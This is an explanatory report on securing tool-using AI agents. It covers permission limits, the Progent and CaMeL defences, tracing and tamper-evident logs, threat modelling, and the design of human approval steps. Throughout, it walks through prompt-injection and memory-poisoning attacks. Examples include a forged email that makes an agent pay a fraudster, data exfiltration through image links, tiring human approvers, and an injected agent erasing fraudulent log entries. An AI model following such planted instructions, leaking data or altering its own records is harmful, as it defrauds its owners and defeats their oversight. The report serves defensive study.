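A designer who wants a quicker test than nine separate limits can check for what software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it out. Parkinson and colleagues note that the danger comes from the combination, not from any single call.

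Meta's Agents Rule of Two is similar. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, in one session an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally or change something. The accounts-payable agent breaks this rule because it reads strangers' emails, queries confidential invoices and makes payments. The words "change something" matter here because a payment to the wrong account changes the company's bank balance without leaking any secrets, so someone looking only for data theft might overlook it.

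The company could comply by splitting the work into two sessions, one that reads the emails and writes notes, and another that reads the notes and the invoice database and makes the payments. But the supplier fraud would still work, because the notes would carry the attacker's account number into the second session. Parkinson and colleagues deal with part of this problem by making the properties "sticky". Once an agent has read untrusted text, the session counts as exposed to it even after the agent gives up access to the source. They acknowledge that this assumes the session's memory is discarded at the end. The accounts-payable agent keeps its notes, so the company would have to treat them as untrusted input.

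An agent with only two of the three properties isn't always safe either. One that reads emails and makes payments, but sees no sensitive data, would satisfy the rule and could still pay a fraudster. The rule also doesn't distinguish between an agent that can spend £10 and one that can spend £10 million. Its advantage is that a team can check an agent against it in a few minutes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "least privilege" for the broader principle that an agent should have only the minimum capabilities for its current task, and that this minimum should change as the task develops. Permissions would belong to the task rather than to a persistent agent identity, and any increase would need explicit authorisation. This comes close to least agency, but it assumes that an agent will do the work.

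### Security and usefulness measured together

A test of restrictions on an agent has to measure how many useful tasks it can still complete, because blocking every action would also make the agent safe. Researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to carry out realistic tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which values, and ordinary code blocks every other call. One of their examples begins when a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email:

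1. At first, the policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A language model proposes adding the tools this requires. Because the change expands the agent's powers, it needs approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the policy narrows so that the agent can message only that account. Narrowing takes effect automatically.
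4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the language model into proposing an email-sending tool, the system flags another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether each change expands or narrows the policy, so the language model can't add a permission unnoticed, even if it proposes a bad change. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agents remained about as useful on both, and only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

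These are large reductions, but the supplier fraud could still succeed through a gap in the design. Suppose the policy first allows a payment to any account, and the agent then finds the attacker's account number in its notes. The language model might narrow the policy to that number, just as it narrowed the Slack messages to "alice". The solver would accept the change automatically because it reduces what the agent can do. Progent controls the growth of an agent's powers but has no independent way to check whether a stored fact is false.

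CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals more directly with where facts come from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model reads only the trusted user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

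For the accounts-payable agent, a rule could require account numbers to come from the company's master records. The rule would block the payment because the attacker's number came from an email, provided that the number kept its label during its month in the notes. CaMeL limits flexibility because the plan comes from the user's request alone. It suits "pay this month's approved invoices" much better than "do whatever Alice's email asks".

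This work has continued in 2026. CaMeLoT adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. This could help with harmful sequences of tool calls, since CaMeL's own rules judge one call at a time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes AgenTRIM, which verifies tools in advance and then filters them at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from a plain-language description of the task. That description can be ambiguous, and an attacker may manipulate the prompt to obtain broader permissions.

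Results from these systems are hard to compare because the field has no agreed criteria. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring the share of attacks prevented, wrongly blocked actions, the burden on users, delays, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of audit records. A company choosing between Progent and CaMeL would want all of these measurements, but the headline attack success rates cover only the first.

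### How much agency is enough?

Critics can object that nobody knows the minimum an agent will need before an open-ended task begins. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. But the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and then to work in another repository.

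The usual reply is to start with little and add more when the task calls for it, as Progent does. Parkinson and colleagues propose a version they call elastic least privilege, in which the agent has a small baseline of authority and can temporarily get more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each grant expires and uses up part of a budget, and the planning model sees the price of each option. They have not yet tested the proposal, and they say it is an open question whether a model would use the prices reliably. One reason to doubt it is a study they cite of 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less powerful one would have been enough.

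Giving an agent more authority on request also depends on the judgement of whoever grants it. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not show that the users were careless. But a user who approves almost every request could easily approve one from an attacker.

Another objection is that a restricted agent is less useful. Pomaranski replies that the restrictions remove only what the task never needed. Existing systems seem to have plenty of unused access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than necessary. Companies could probably remove much of this access without disrupting work. The reply is weaker for autonomy, because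 each approval takes someone's time and a fixed plan can't respond to surprises. The Progent and CaMeL results are encouraging, but benchmark tasks are defined in advance, and restrictions are most likely to hinder open-ended work.

The principle also provides no way to measure agency. Designers cannot use "no more autonomy than the task needs" to determine whether one agent has more agency than another, or how much is too much. Two of the 2026 proposals try to provide numerical measures.

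In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, a permission to read might cost 1, to write 3 and to administer a system 9. A multiplier then raises the cost as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − φ), where φ is the share of that combination the session already contains. Under the Rule of Two, the accounts-payable agent would have a multiplier of 1.5 after reading the emails and 3 after also opening the confidential invoices. If it then asked for the banking tool, the system would refuse outright. Parkinson and colleagues stress that administrators choose these costs, which do not estimate the probability or size of a loss.

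Parisel instead measures how far an agent's actions reach across an organisation. The company's resources form a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and teams at depth 2. The distance between two resources is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. With F at 1, two resources in the same team are about 0.03 apart, two in different teams of one department 0.125, and two in different departments 0.5. Parisel uses these distances to decide which links between agents matter, then counts the actions of every agent that a given agent can influence as part of its "effective autonomy". The dispute agent's total could therefore include payments it has no permission to make.

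This captures something a list of permissions leaves out, but the company still has to choose the threshold at which a link counts. The distance also ignores what the agent does to a resource. For example, the distance between reading a bank account's balance and emptying the account is zero, because both concern the same account.

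## What must be observable in an agent, and what do records miss?

Even a carefully limited agent usually makes some decisions itself, and someone has to watch how it uses that freedom. OWASP therefore pairs least agency with strong observability, the ability to see and reconstruct what an agent did, why, and with which tools and data. HUMAN Security argues that neither principle works alone, because a company that keeps no records can't tell where its restricted agent is still doing harm, and records alone don't prevent an agent from overreaching.

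Suppose the accounts-payable agent's banking tool refuses any payment above £5,000. This limits the loss from any single payment, but the company needs a record of payments to notice that the agent has made five payments of £4,900 to the same new account.

### Repudiation and untraceability

The corresponding threat in OWASP's list is T8, repudiation and untraceability. To repudiate an action is to deny having taken it, which is easy when nobody can show who or what took it. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company automates its employees' expense claims and has an agent keep the logs. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent remove fraudulent transactions from the logs. In another scenario, which involves no attacker, a company in a regulated industry has faulty logging, so it can't show whether its agent's decisions followed the rules.

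Poor logs are a bigger problem with agents than with ordinary software. An investigator can often read ordinary code and work out what the program did with a given input, but an agent's model may choose different steps when given the same input again. OWASP adds that agents often follow several lines of reasoning and action in parallel. For both reasons, a record made at the time may be the only reliable account of what happened.

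Sotiropoulos tells companies not to run agents without telemetry, the records that software sends out automatically as it works. The expense-claims case suggests that companies should also prevent any model from editing the log. The ordinary software that carries out the tool calls can record them instead.

### What a usable trace holds

A trace is the linked record of the steps in one agent run. Oracle's *Open Agent Specification Tracing (Agent Spec Tracing)* defines it as a tree of spans, where a span is a period of time that groups events and an event is a fact about a single moment. A session of the accounts-payable agent could be one large span, with smaller spans inside it for each model call, memory search and payment.

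OWASP's *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* describes what each span should contain. With identity and approvals added, a usable trace holds:

- *Inputs and their origin*: the message or event that started the run, and the source of each piece of text the model read.
- *Plan*: the steps the model proposed and the reasons it wrote for them.
- *Model calls*: the model's name and settings, the exact prompt and the response.
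- *Tool calls*: the tool, the values the model passed to it, and the result or error.
- *Memory*: what the agent searched for, found and saved.
- *Identity*: the agent, its version and credentials, and the person whose authority it was using.
- *Approvals*: who approved an action, when, and what the approval screen showed.

The identity of the user who delegated authority to an agent is easy to lose when one service calls another. Kubernetes' *Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on a widely used server-management system, suggests passing along an identifier for that user. The contents of the approval screen also matter because, as HUMAN Security points out, an audit trail may show only that a person clicked "OK" when a manipulated agent had talked them into it.

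In the supplier fraud, suppose the forged email arrives on 2 March and the agent pays on 2 April. On 5 May, the real supplier asks why nobody has paid its invoice. A good trace would contain these entries:

| Date | Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Input | An email from outside the company, with its message number and sender's address |
| 2 March | Model call | The full email in the prompt, and the model's stated reason: finance has already checked the new details |
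| 2 March | Memory write | Note 118: the supplier's account ends in 4471, "verified"; source: the email; approval: none |
| 2 April | Input | A genuine invoice from the supplier for £4,200 |
| 2 April | Tool call | A search of the invoice database, which returns a matching record |
| 2 April | Memory read | Note 118 |
| 2 April | Tool call | A payment of £4,200 to the account ending in 4471, using the agent's bank credentials; approval: none; result: paid |

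An investigator would start with the payment and work backwards. The account number matches note 118, which came from the email. The trace also lacks entries that a legitimate change of account would have produced, such as a message from finance or a search of the company's master records, so the investigator knows that only the attacker's claim supported the word "verified". Staff can then delete the note, look for others from the same sender and check whether the agent has paid that account before.

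This works only because the note's number appears in both sessions. Without it, staff could see from the April trace that the agent found an account number in its memory, but not how it got there. OWASP recommends recording the source of every memory update and keeping a history of changes, so that staff can see what was in the agent's memory on a particular day.

### Detection, investigation and accountability

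Companies use these records to catch an attack during a run, investigate it afterwards, and answer to outsiders. Each use has different requirements for the records.

Alerts need to arrive in time for someone to act on them. OWASP suggests alerts for unusually frequent changes to memory, for chains of tool calls that get round a policy, and for requests that someone refused and later approved under suspicious conditions. SC Media reports that OWASP's warning signs for cascading failures include rapid spread and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action. The accounts-payable system could raise an alert whenever the agent is about to pay a supplier into a new account. It would also have to hold the payment until someone had checked it, because the money would be gone by the time anyone read an alert in the next morning's report.

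For an investigation, completeness matters more than speed. Nobody knew on 2 March that the email would be important, so a system that only saved details of suspicious events would probably have discarded it.

Outsiders such as the supplier, the bank or an auditor also need a reason to trust records that the company made about itself, and they need to know who acted. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker exploits weak authentication to act under another user's identity, so the log shows the wrong person as responsible. Birkholz's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* proposes a standard format for agent records that covers log integrity, access control and data protection, and considers the requirements of financial regulators.

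### Tamper-evident logs

OWASP's countermeasures for T8 include signing logs cryptographically and making them immutable. A common way to reveal changes is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and changing a single digit of the data gives a different hash. In a simple chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

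H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. If someone alters the entry for the March email, its stored hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the match for the next entry. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from that point on. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to a separate system, or by signing entries with a key that the agent and its administrators can't reach.

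Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its agent governance toolkit, includes a "Merkle-chained" log. In a Merkle tree, a program combines hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole set. This structure can let a company prove that one entry belongs to the log without disclosing the others. The company could then show the entry for a supplier's payment to that supplier and keep other suppliers' invoices private.

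These methods reveal changes to an entry after the software has written it. They can't show that an entry is true or that the software recorded everything it should have.

### Shared formats

The accounts-payable agent, the dispute agent and the bank's software may come from different suppliers, and their records are slow to join if each product uses its own names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from software, now has conventions for generative AI that standardise some of those names. AutoControl's *Agent Observability (GenAI OpenTelemetry Spans)* gives examples, including "gen_ai.request.model" for the model, "gen_ai.tool.name" for the tool, and fields for the number of tokens the model read and wrote.

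Some products still use formats that predate the official conventions, such as OpenInference. Kubernetes recommends converting the field names in these formats. Security teams often use another format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF). OWASP maps agents' actions to OCSF events so that a tool call appears in the same monitoring software as a failed login.

Shared field names don't guarantee that a record contains useful information. The fields in AutoControl's examples would show that the agent called the banking tool and how many tokens the model used, which helps with tracking cost and performance. They would not show which account received the money. In its tracing guidance, OWASP asks developers to attach the exact inputs and outputs of every call, which would include the account.

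### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) builds on both formats and adds a way to intervene. Michael Bargury of Zenity co-created the standard, which the ACS project launched on 27 May 2026. On 2 September, OWASP (2026) announced that the project had become part of its work on generative AI security. ACS shares much of its wording with OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* and probably grew out of it. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.

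ACS has three layers. The *Instrument* layer places hooks in the agent's software, where the agent stops and consults a separate program called a Guardian Agent. The guardian can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action (Fogel, 2026, *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*). The *Trace* layer records the agent's steps and the guardian's decisions in OpenTelemetry or OCSF. The *Inspect* layer keeps an inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores as they change. An investigator could check the inventory to see whether the company had replaced the model between March and April.

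Much of what the investigator needs is optional, however. In the draft text of version 0.1.0, the Agent Control Standard has a mandatory core and several "profiles" that a company can add:

| What the fraud investigation needs | Status in the ACS draft |
|---|---|
| The payment request and its result | Mandatory hooks |
| The moment when the agent saved the note | Recommended hook |
| Records in a shared format | Optional Trace profile |
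| The origin of the account number | Optional Provenance profile |
| A hash chain that covers the contents of each request | Optional Audit profile; recommended in the core |

The core includes a hash chain, but the chain may cover only facts about each step and not the request. With the Audit profile, the chain also covers a hash of the request, so a later change to the recorded account number would be detectable. A buyer who asks only whether a product supports ACS could therefore get one that records the payment but not the note that prompted it. A better question is which hooks and profiles the product supports.

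The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is also still at version 0.1, which its roadmap describes as a public preview. A sample guardian and software to convert ACS records to OpenTelemetry are planned for version 1. Fogel and Bargury support the standard, but both work for companies that sell protection for agents (Pillar Security in Fogel's case), so their support doesn't show that it works well in practice.

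### Harm spread over normal steps

Even a complete trace may contain no step that looks wrong. Lakera, a company that sells AI security software, describes a hijacked agent that still uses approved tools and whose logs show normal API calls (requests from one program to another). OWASP says tool misuse can also consist of a long sequence of seemingly legitimate actions, and Microsoft describes a similar problem, which it calls "session context contamination".

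The supplier fraud fits this pattern because each of its steps is something the agent also does on an ordinary day, so a monitor that judged each step separately would find nothing. HUMAN Security advises defenders to track sequences of behaviour, but tracking one whole session would also miss this fraud, because the March session contains no payment and the April session contains no malicious email. The monitor needs a rule that connects the two sessions, such as "never pay an account whose only source is an outside email". To apply that rule, it needs a record of where the note came from.

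In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims, which the agent flags at first but gradually comes to treat as normal. A monitor that learns what is normal from recent records of the same activity could also come to accept them, so the company should compare new activity with activity from a period that staff have already checked.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose the company pays 5,000 invoices a month, one of them fraudulent, and its monitor always catches the fraud but also flags 1% of legitimate payments. Staff would receive about 51 alerts a month, 50 of them false, and could probably check them all properly. With 500,000 payments and the same false alarm rate, they would receive about 5,000 alerts. An attacker could also trigger more on purpose, a threat OWASP lists as T10.

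### Private data and the cost of keeping it

A trace that holds every prompt also holds whatever was in the supplier mailbox, including names, bank details and complaints. Anyone who breaks into the log gets a copy. OWASP suggests hashing, shortening or removing sensitive data, but each method can destroy evidence. If the software had removed the text of the March email, the investigator would not see the claim that finance had checked the account.

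Hashing the account number keeps more of the evidence, since two entries with the same hash almost certainly contain the same number. But a plain hash hides short numbers badly. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The storage needed for an agent's records can grow faster than its work, because each prompt repeats the steps before it. Suppose a run has 20 model calls, and the prompts start at 1,000 tokens and grow by 1,000 with each call. Saving every prompt in full means storing 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens, although only 20,000 of them are new. Software can avoid most of this repetition by saving each new piece of text once and referring back to it.

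Companies also save money by deleting old traces or keeping only a sample. Joch's *Trace*, documentation for a small open-source project, gives example settings that keep every trace for only 30 days. Those settings would have deleted both relevant sessions before the supplier complained on 5 May. If the company instead kept a random one in ten sessions, the chance of having both would be 1 in 100. It could keep full records of payments, changes of account and memory writes for as long as a dispute might arise, and sample only the routine searches.

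### Written reasoning as evidence

OWASP asks developers to record the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and ACS defines a traceable agent partly as one whose actions people can trace back to the reasoning behind them. The written reasoning is a useful but incomplete record of why the model acted, because the model generates it too and may leave out something that influenced its choice.

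In April, the accounts-payable agent might write that the invoice matches and the account is verified. An investigator should treat this as a lead and check it against the tool calls and memory reads, which the surrounding software recorded independently of the model's explanation. To test whether note 118 caused the payment, the investigator could run a copy of the agent with a fake bank account, many times with the note and many times without it, because the model may vary from run to run. The test also requires the original prompt and the model's settings, which the company may have deleted to protect privacy or save money.

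## How does a designer get from a catalogue to a design?

Designers use threat modelling to work out what could go wrong before an agent goes live, for example whether a false note could lead it to pay a fraudster. A catalogue helps by suggesting what to look for. The designer still has to draw the system, select the entries that apply, write a scenario for each, estimate its likelihood and impact, choose a control, and record what risk remains and who accepts it.

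### The accounts-payable agent, step by step

The designer starts with a data flow diagram, which has a box for each program, data store and outside party, and an arrow for each flow of data between them. A trust boundary is a line on the diagram where data or requests pass between parties that the company trusts to different degrees. The accounts-payable agent has obvious boundaries between the suppliers and the mailbox, between the agent and the bank, and between the two agents. The designer should also draw one between the agent's notes and the payment step, because the notes can contain text from strangers. This boundary is easy to miss because the notes sit on the company's own server, so a diagram based on network connections would treat them as trusted.

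The designer next selects entries. OWASP's capability questions leave 15 threats to consider for this agent, and the Agentic Top 10 is a shorter starting point. Writing down why each rejected entry doesn't apply is useful because the reason may stop being true. Unexpected code execution (ASI05) is irrelevant while the agent can't run code, but would become relevant if someone gave it a spreadsheet tool that runs macros.

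For each remaining entry, the designer needs a scenario that describes what starts the problem, which parts of the system it passes through, what the agent does and what the company loses. "Memory poisoning" is too vague to design against, but a designer can see several places to add a control in a scenario such as "A forged email puts a false account number in the agent's notes, and the agent pays the next invoice to that account."

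The designer can then rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply them, as Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues do in *MATRA* (2026), a threat-modelling method for agents. In the table below, a likelihood of 3 means the company expects the event at least once a year, 2 means once every one to ten years, and 1 means less often. An impact of 3 is a loss above £50,000, 2 is a loss of £1,000 to £50,000, and 1 is a smaller loss. The company's largest supplier bills it £60,000 a month, so one misdirected payment could have an impact of 3.

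The designer should prefer a control that works even if an attacker misleads the model. A banking tool that ignores account numbers from the model is safer than an instruction telling the model to treat new account numbers as suspicious. After choosing a control, the designer estimates the risk again.

The remaining risks go into a risk register, a list of risks and their owners that the company keeps up to date. Witte's *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), a draft guide for NIST, explains how registers for individual systems can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior managers see those risks. The person who accepts a risk should have authority over the money it could cost, so a developer can't sensibly accept the risk of a £60,000 loss on the finance department's behalf.

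| Entry | Scenario | Risk before | Control | Risk after | What remains, and who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A supplier hides text in an email that makes the agent handle its invoices first | 3 × 1 = 3 | Staff check a weekly sample of the agent's work | 3 × 1 = 3 | The whole risk; head of accounts payable |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The bank's reply is slow, so the agent tries again and pays an invoice twice | 2 × 2 = 4 | The banking tool rejects a second payment for the same invoice number | 1 × 2 = 2 | A supplier sends the same bill under a new number; head of accounts payable |
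| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A thief copies the agent's bank credentials and makes payments directly | 2 × 3 = 6 | Each credential covers one payment and works only from the company's server | 1 × 3 = 3 | An intruder gets into that server; head of IT |
| ASI06 Memory Poisoning | A forged email puts a false account number in the notes, and the agent pays it | 3 × 3 = 9 | The banking tool takes account numbers only from the master records, and finance phones the supplier before changing them | 1 × 3 = 3 | A fraudster also deceives finance; finance director |
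| ASI08 Cascading Failures | The dispute agent wrongly marks 40 invoices as settled, and the accounts-payable agent pays them | 2 × 2 = 4 | Payments stop if the dispute agent settles more than ten invoices in a day | 1 × 2 = 2 | Up to ten wrong payments a day; head of accounts payable |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A clerk skips the phone call because the agent says the account is "verified" | 2 × 3 = 6 | The approval screen leaves out the agent's opinion, and a second person approves the first payment to a new account | 1 × 3 = 3 | Both people are careless or dishonest; finance director |

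These ratings are invented, and another designer might choose different ones. The ASI01 risk stays the same because the agent's job is to read suppliers' emails, and no available control reliably stops a model from following instructions hidden in them. Sampling may reveal the favouritism afterwards. The company can accept the risk only because it loses little money when a supplier jumps the queue. If the company later let the agent negotiate discounts, the same weakness could cost much more, and the head of accounts payable would have to reconsider.

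The ASI09 scenario exists only because the control for ASI06 relies on a person, so the designer has to go back to the diagram after choosing controls.

### MATRA's analysis of OpenClaw

MATRA starts from possible losses instead of catalogue entries. The analyst lists the system's assets and asks the system's owner what would happen if each one lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For each serious outcome, the analyst then works backwards by drawing an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the outcome into objectives the attacker must achieve, techniques for achieving them, and the exact routes those techniques could take through this system. The analyst uses OWASP's lists, ATLAS and other catalogues to find techniques. This order saves a team from spending days on a catalogued risk that could do it little harm, although an owner may overlook a loss that the team would have found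 by starting from a catalogue.

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose security problems helped prompt Microsoft's revised taxonomy. They modelled a developer who runs an online booking business alone. The developer instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent also answers customers' support emails. It can run commands, browse the web, edit files and query the live customer database. They identified seven assets and nine harmful outcomes, eight of which had a high impact.

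In the most detailed example, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' personal data. The attack has two objectives, redirecting the agent and getting the data out of the system. MATRA rates each objective by its easiest route, because an attacker can choose which route to take, and then takes the lower of the two ratings, because the attacker must achieve both objectives.

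The obvious defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the agent's commands have no network access. This prevents the agent from uploading data with a command, but it doesn't lower the risk score because two other routes are still easy. The agent can send data with its email tool, which runs outside the sandbox, or put the data into the web address of an image in a Telegram message, since the app fetches the image automatically.

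| Outcome | Default risk | Controls | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer steals other customers' data | 9 | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| A customer steals other customers' data | 9 | The sandbox, a list of permitted email recipients, and removal of data from links in replies | 3 |
| A competitor plants an instruction on a web page, and the agent's database query overloads the booking platform | 9 | Limits on the cost, duration and number of queries | 3 |
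| The agent corrupts booking records by mistake | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The controls that lowered the scores all limit what the agent can do after something has gone wrong, and none makes the model harder to fool. Van hamme and colleagues leave the likelihood of a successful injection at "high" throughout the customer example because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

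The result also applies to the accounts-payable agent. Under MATRA's rules, keeping bank details out of the agent's notes would not change the score, because an attacker could still send the account number with a fake invoice.

The scores are expert estimates, and nobody attacked a running system to check them. The scale is also coarse. A high-impact outcome can't score below 3, and all three outcomes end up there, so the scores can't show which set of controls works best. The score of 6 for corrupted records may also be too high. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact of an accidental corruption as moderate, but they score each outcome by its worst case, which here is a deliberate attack. With the accidental rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3.

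Read-only access limits what the agent can do, and the scores don't measure this loss. In the scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a query that cancels the paid ones as well. Read-only access would prevent this mistake, but it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent. The agent could then still cancel bookings, though they don't score this option.

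Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their way of combining ratings may underestimate the risk when several moderately easy routes interact. They have tested the method on only one agent, so it might need changes to handle a mistake that spreads from the dispute agent to the accounts-payable agent.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

Building an attack tree for every serious outcome takes time, and an agent that searches the staff handbook needs less scrutiny than one that pays bills. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes sorting a company's agents into three tiers and applying stricter controls to the higher tiers.

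An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, which include its authority to act, its memory, the sensitivity of its data and how easily people can undo its actions. A 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. If the highest score is 2, the agent is medium-risk, and an agent with only 1s is normally low-risk. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of harmless properties should offset a dangerous one. One of their examples, an agent that advises people on decisions, has an average score of only 1.42 but is high-risk because it may handle regulated data such as medical records.

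Low-risk agents get documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Medium-risk agents also need measures such as an emergency stop and closer monitoring. For high-risk agents, the framework recommends outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the launch.

The accounts-payable agent is clearly high-risk because it scores 3 for its authority to carry out transactions, its long-term memory and its ability to act without supervision. Requiring approval for every payment would reduce the autonomy score to 1, but the agent's memory alone would keep it in the high tier. The tier therefore reflects the kind of agent the company has much more than how well the company has protected it.

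Liu and colleagues rate their example of a payment agent as medium-risk, which is hard to reconcile with their framework's definitions. They describe this type of agent as able to execute financial or commercial actions, yet give it a 1 for authority to act, a score they reserve for agents that only read or advise. A company that copied the example instead of scoring its own agent could choose controls that are too weak.

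The tiers also distinguish between agents less than they could. Of the seven example agents, four are high-risk and three are medium-risk, including a tool that only suggests code to a programmer. A company with twenty high-risk agents could not tell from the tiers which to examine first. Two useful considerations missing from the twelve dimensions are how much error the field can tolerate and how complex the task is. Both appear in Singapore's guidance on agents, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises it.

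### Designing the approval step

Human approval is a common control for high-risk agents, but it often fails under attack. Microsoft reports that its red team exploited this weakness more consistently than any other in a year of tests. The testers wore people down with repeated requests, influenced models that controlled when to ask for approval, and split harmful actions into steps that each seemed too minor to review. In several tests, an outside message led to serious harm without any human action after the agent was started.

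Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat the approval screen as a security control and audit it like any other.

The first is to split compound actions. Suppose the agent asks a clerk to approve "update the supplier's details and settle its account". The clerk may think mainly about whether the company owes the money, and approve a new bank account number along with the payment. If the agent sent two separate requests, the clerk would consider the account number on its own.

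The software should also write the summary from the tool call instead of the agent's description. In the supplier fraud, the agent might describe the action as "a routine payment to a verified supplier", whereas the tool call is for a payment of £4,200 to the account ending in 4471. The second version is more accurate, but the clerk still can't see from it that the account is new. The software should therefore compare the account number with the master records and display any difference.

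Approval should be stricter for actions that are harder to undo or affect more people. For the accounts-payable agent, the tiers could look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Put an invoice on hold | Yes | None |
| Pay a matched invoice to a registered account | Usually, with the supplier's help | One person once payments to that supplier pass £5,000 in a week |
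| Change a supplier's account number | Yes, until the next payment | One person, who phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Make the first payment to a new account | Rarely, if the account belongs to a fraudster | Two people |

Tiers also save time. If the company pays 5,000 invoices a month and each approval takes two minutes, checking them all would take about 167 hours. If 40 suppliers a month change their account numbers and each phone call to confirm a change takes ten minutes, the calls would take less than seven hours, so staff would have time to make them carefully.

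Finally, the designer should use fixed rules in ordinary code to determine when the agent needs approval. If this is left to the model, an attacker who can influence the model may be able to bypass approval. The £5,000 rule applies to a week's total, so splitting a payment doesn't avoid it.

OWASP gives somewhat different advice in its entry on overwhelmed reviewers (T10). It suggests adjusting oversight according to risk, context and confidence, so that people can concentrate on unusual, high-risk cases. This could reduce the number of requests, but relaxing a check because the model is confident would be dangerous, since the forged email was written to make it confident. The two approaches are compatible if fixed rules set the minimum and the adjustable system can only add checks.

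Microsoft also recommends watching how often the agent asks for approval. If requests to change accounts rise from the usual 40 a week to 200, someone may be trying to tire the reviewers, and the company could pause all changes until it knows why.

### From catalogue entries to audits and contracts

Auditors and buyers usually work from a standard with requirements that a company can meet or fail. OWASP's entries describe risks and suggest countermeasures but don't define what counts as compliance, so a contract that only requires a supplier to "comply with the OWASP Top 10" would be hard to enforce. A crosswalk, a table that maps the entries of one catalogue or standard to those of another, helps connect OWASP's risks to a standard's requirements.

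OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on 25 May, maps the Agentic Top 10 to AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have their agents certified. The mapping runs in both directions, so an auditor can look up which agent risks an AIUC-1 requirement addresses, and a designer worried about memory poisoning can find the related requirements.

The crosswalk also lists eight areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agent identity, limits on agents while they run, and proof of where components came from. This list may be the most useful part for a buyer. A company buying an accounts-payable agent from a certified supplier could add contract terms for these areas, such as requiring the agent to have its own bank credentials and the supplier to give notice before changing a tool.

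A requirement that maps to a risk concerns the same subject, but it may still be too weak to deal with the risk. A requirement for human approval could map to ASI09 even if the approver sees only the agent's own summary. A stronger contract would turn the scenario into a requirement the buyer can test, such as "The banking tool rejects any account number that is not in the buyer's master records."

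Vendors map their products to catalogues too. In an article about its agent-building product Copilot Studio and its management software Agent 365, Microsoft links specific features to nine of the ten OWASP entries. The exception is ASI06, memory poisoning, which matters most in the supplier fraud. Microsoft refers readers to a separate document that covers every entry, so the products may still have a defence against it. Some of the links are loose. Microsoft connects insecure communication between agents (ASI07) with the ability to disable or restrict an agent, which limits the damage from a forged message but doesn't help another agent detect the forgery.

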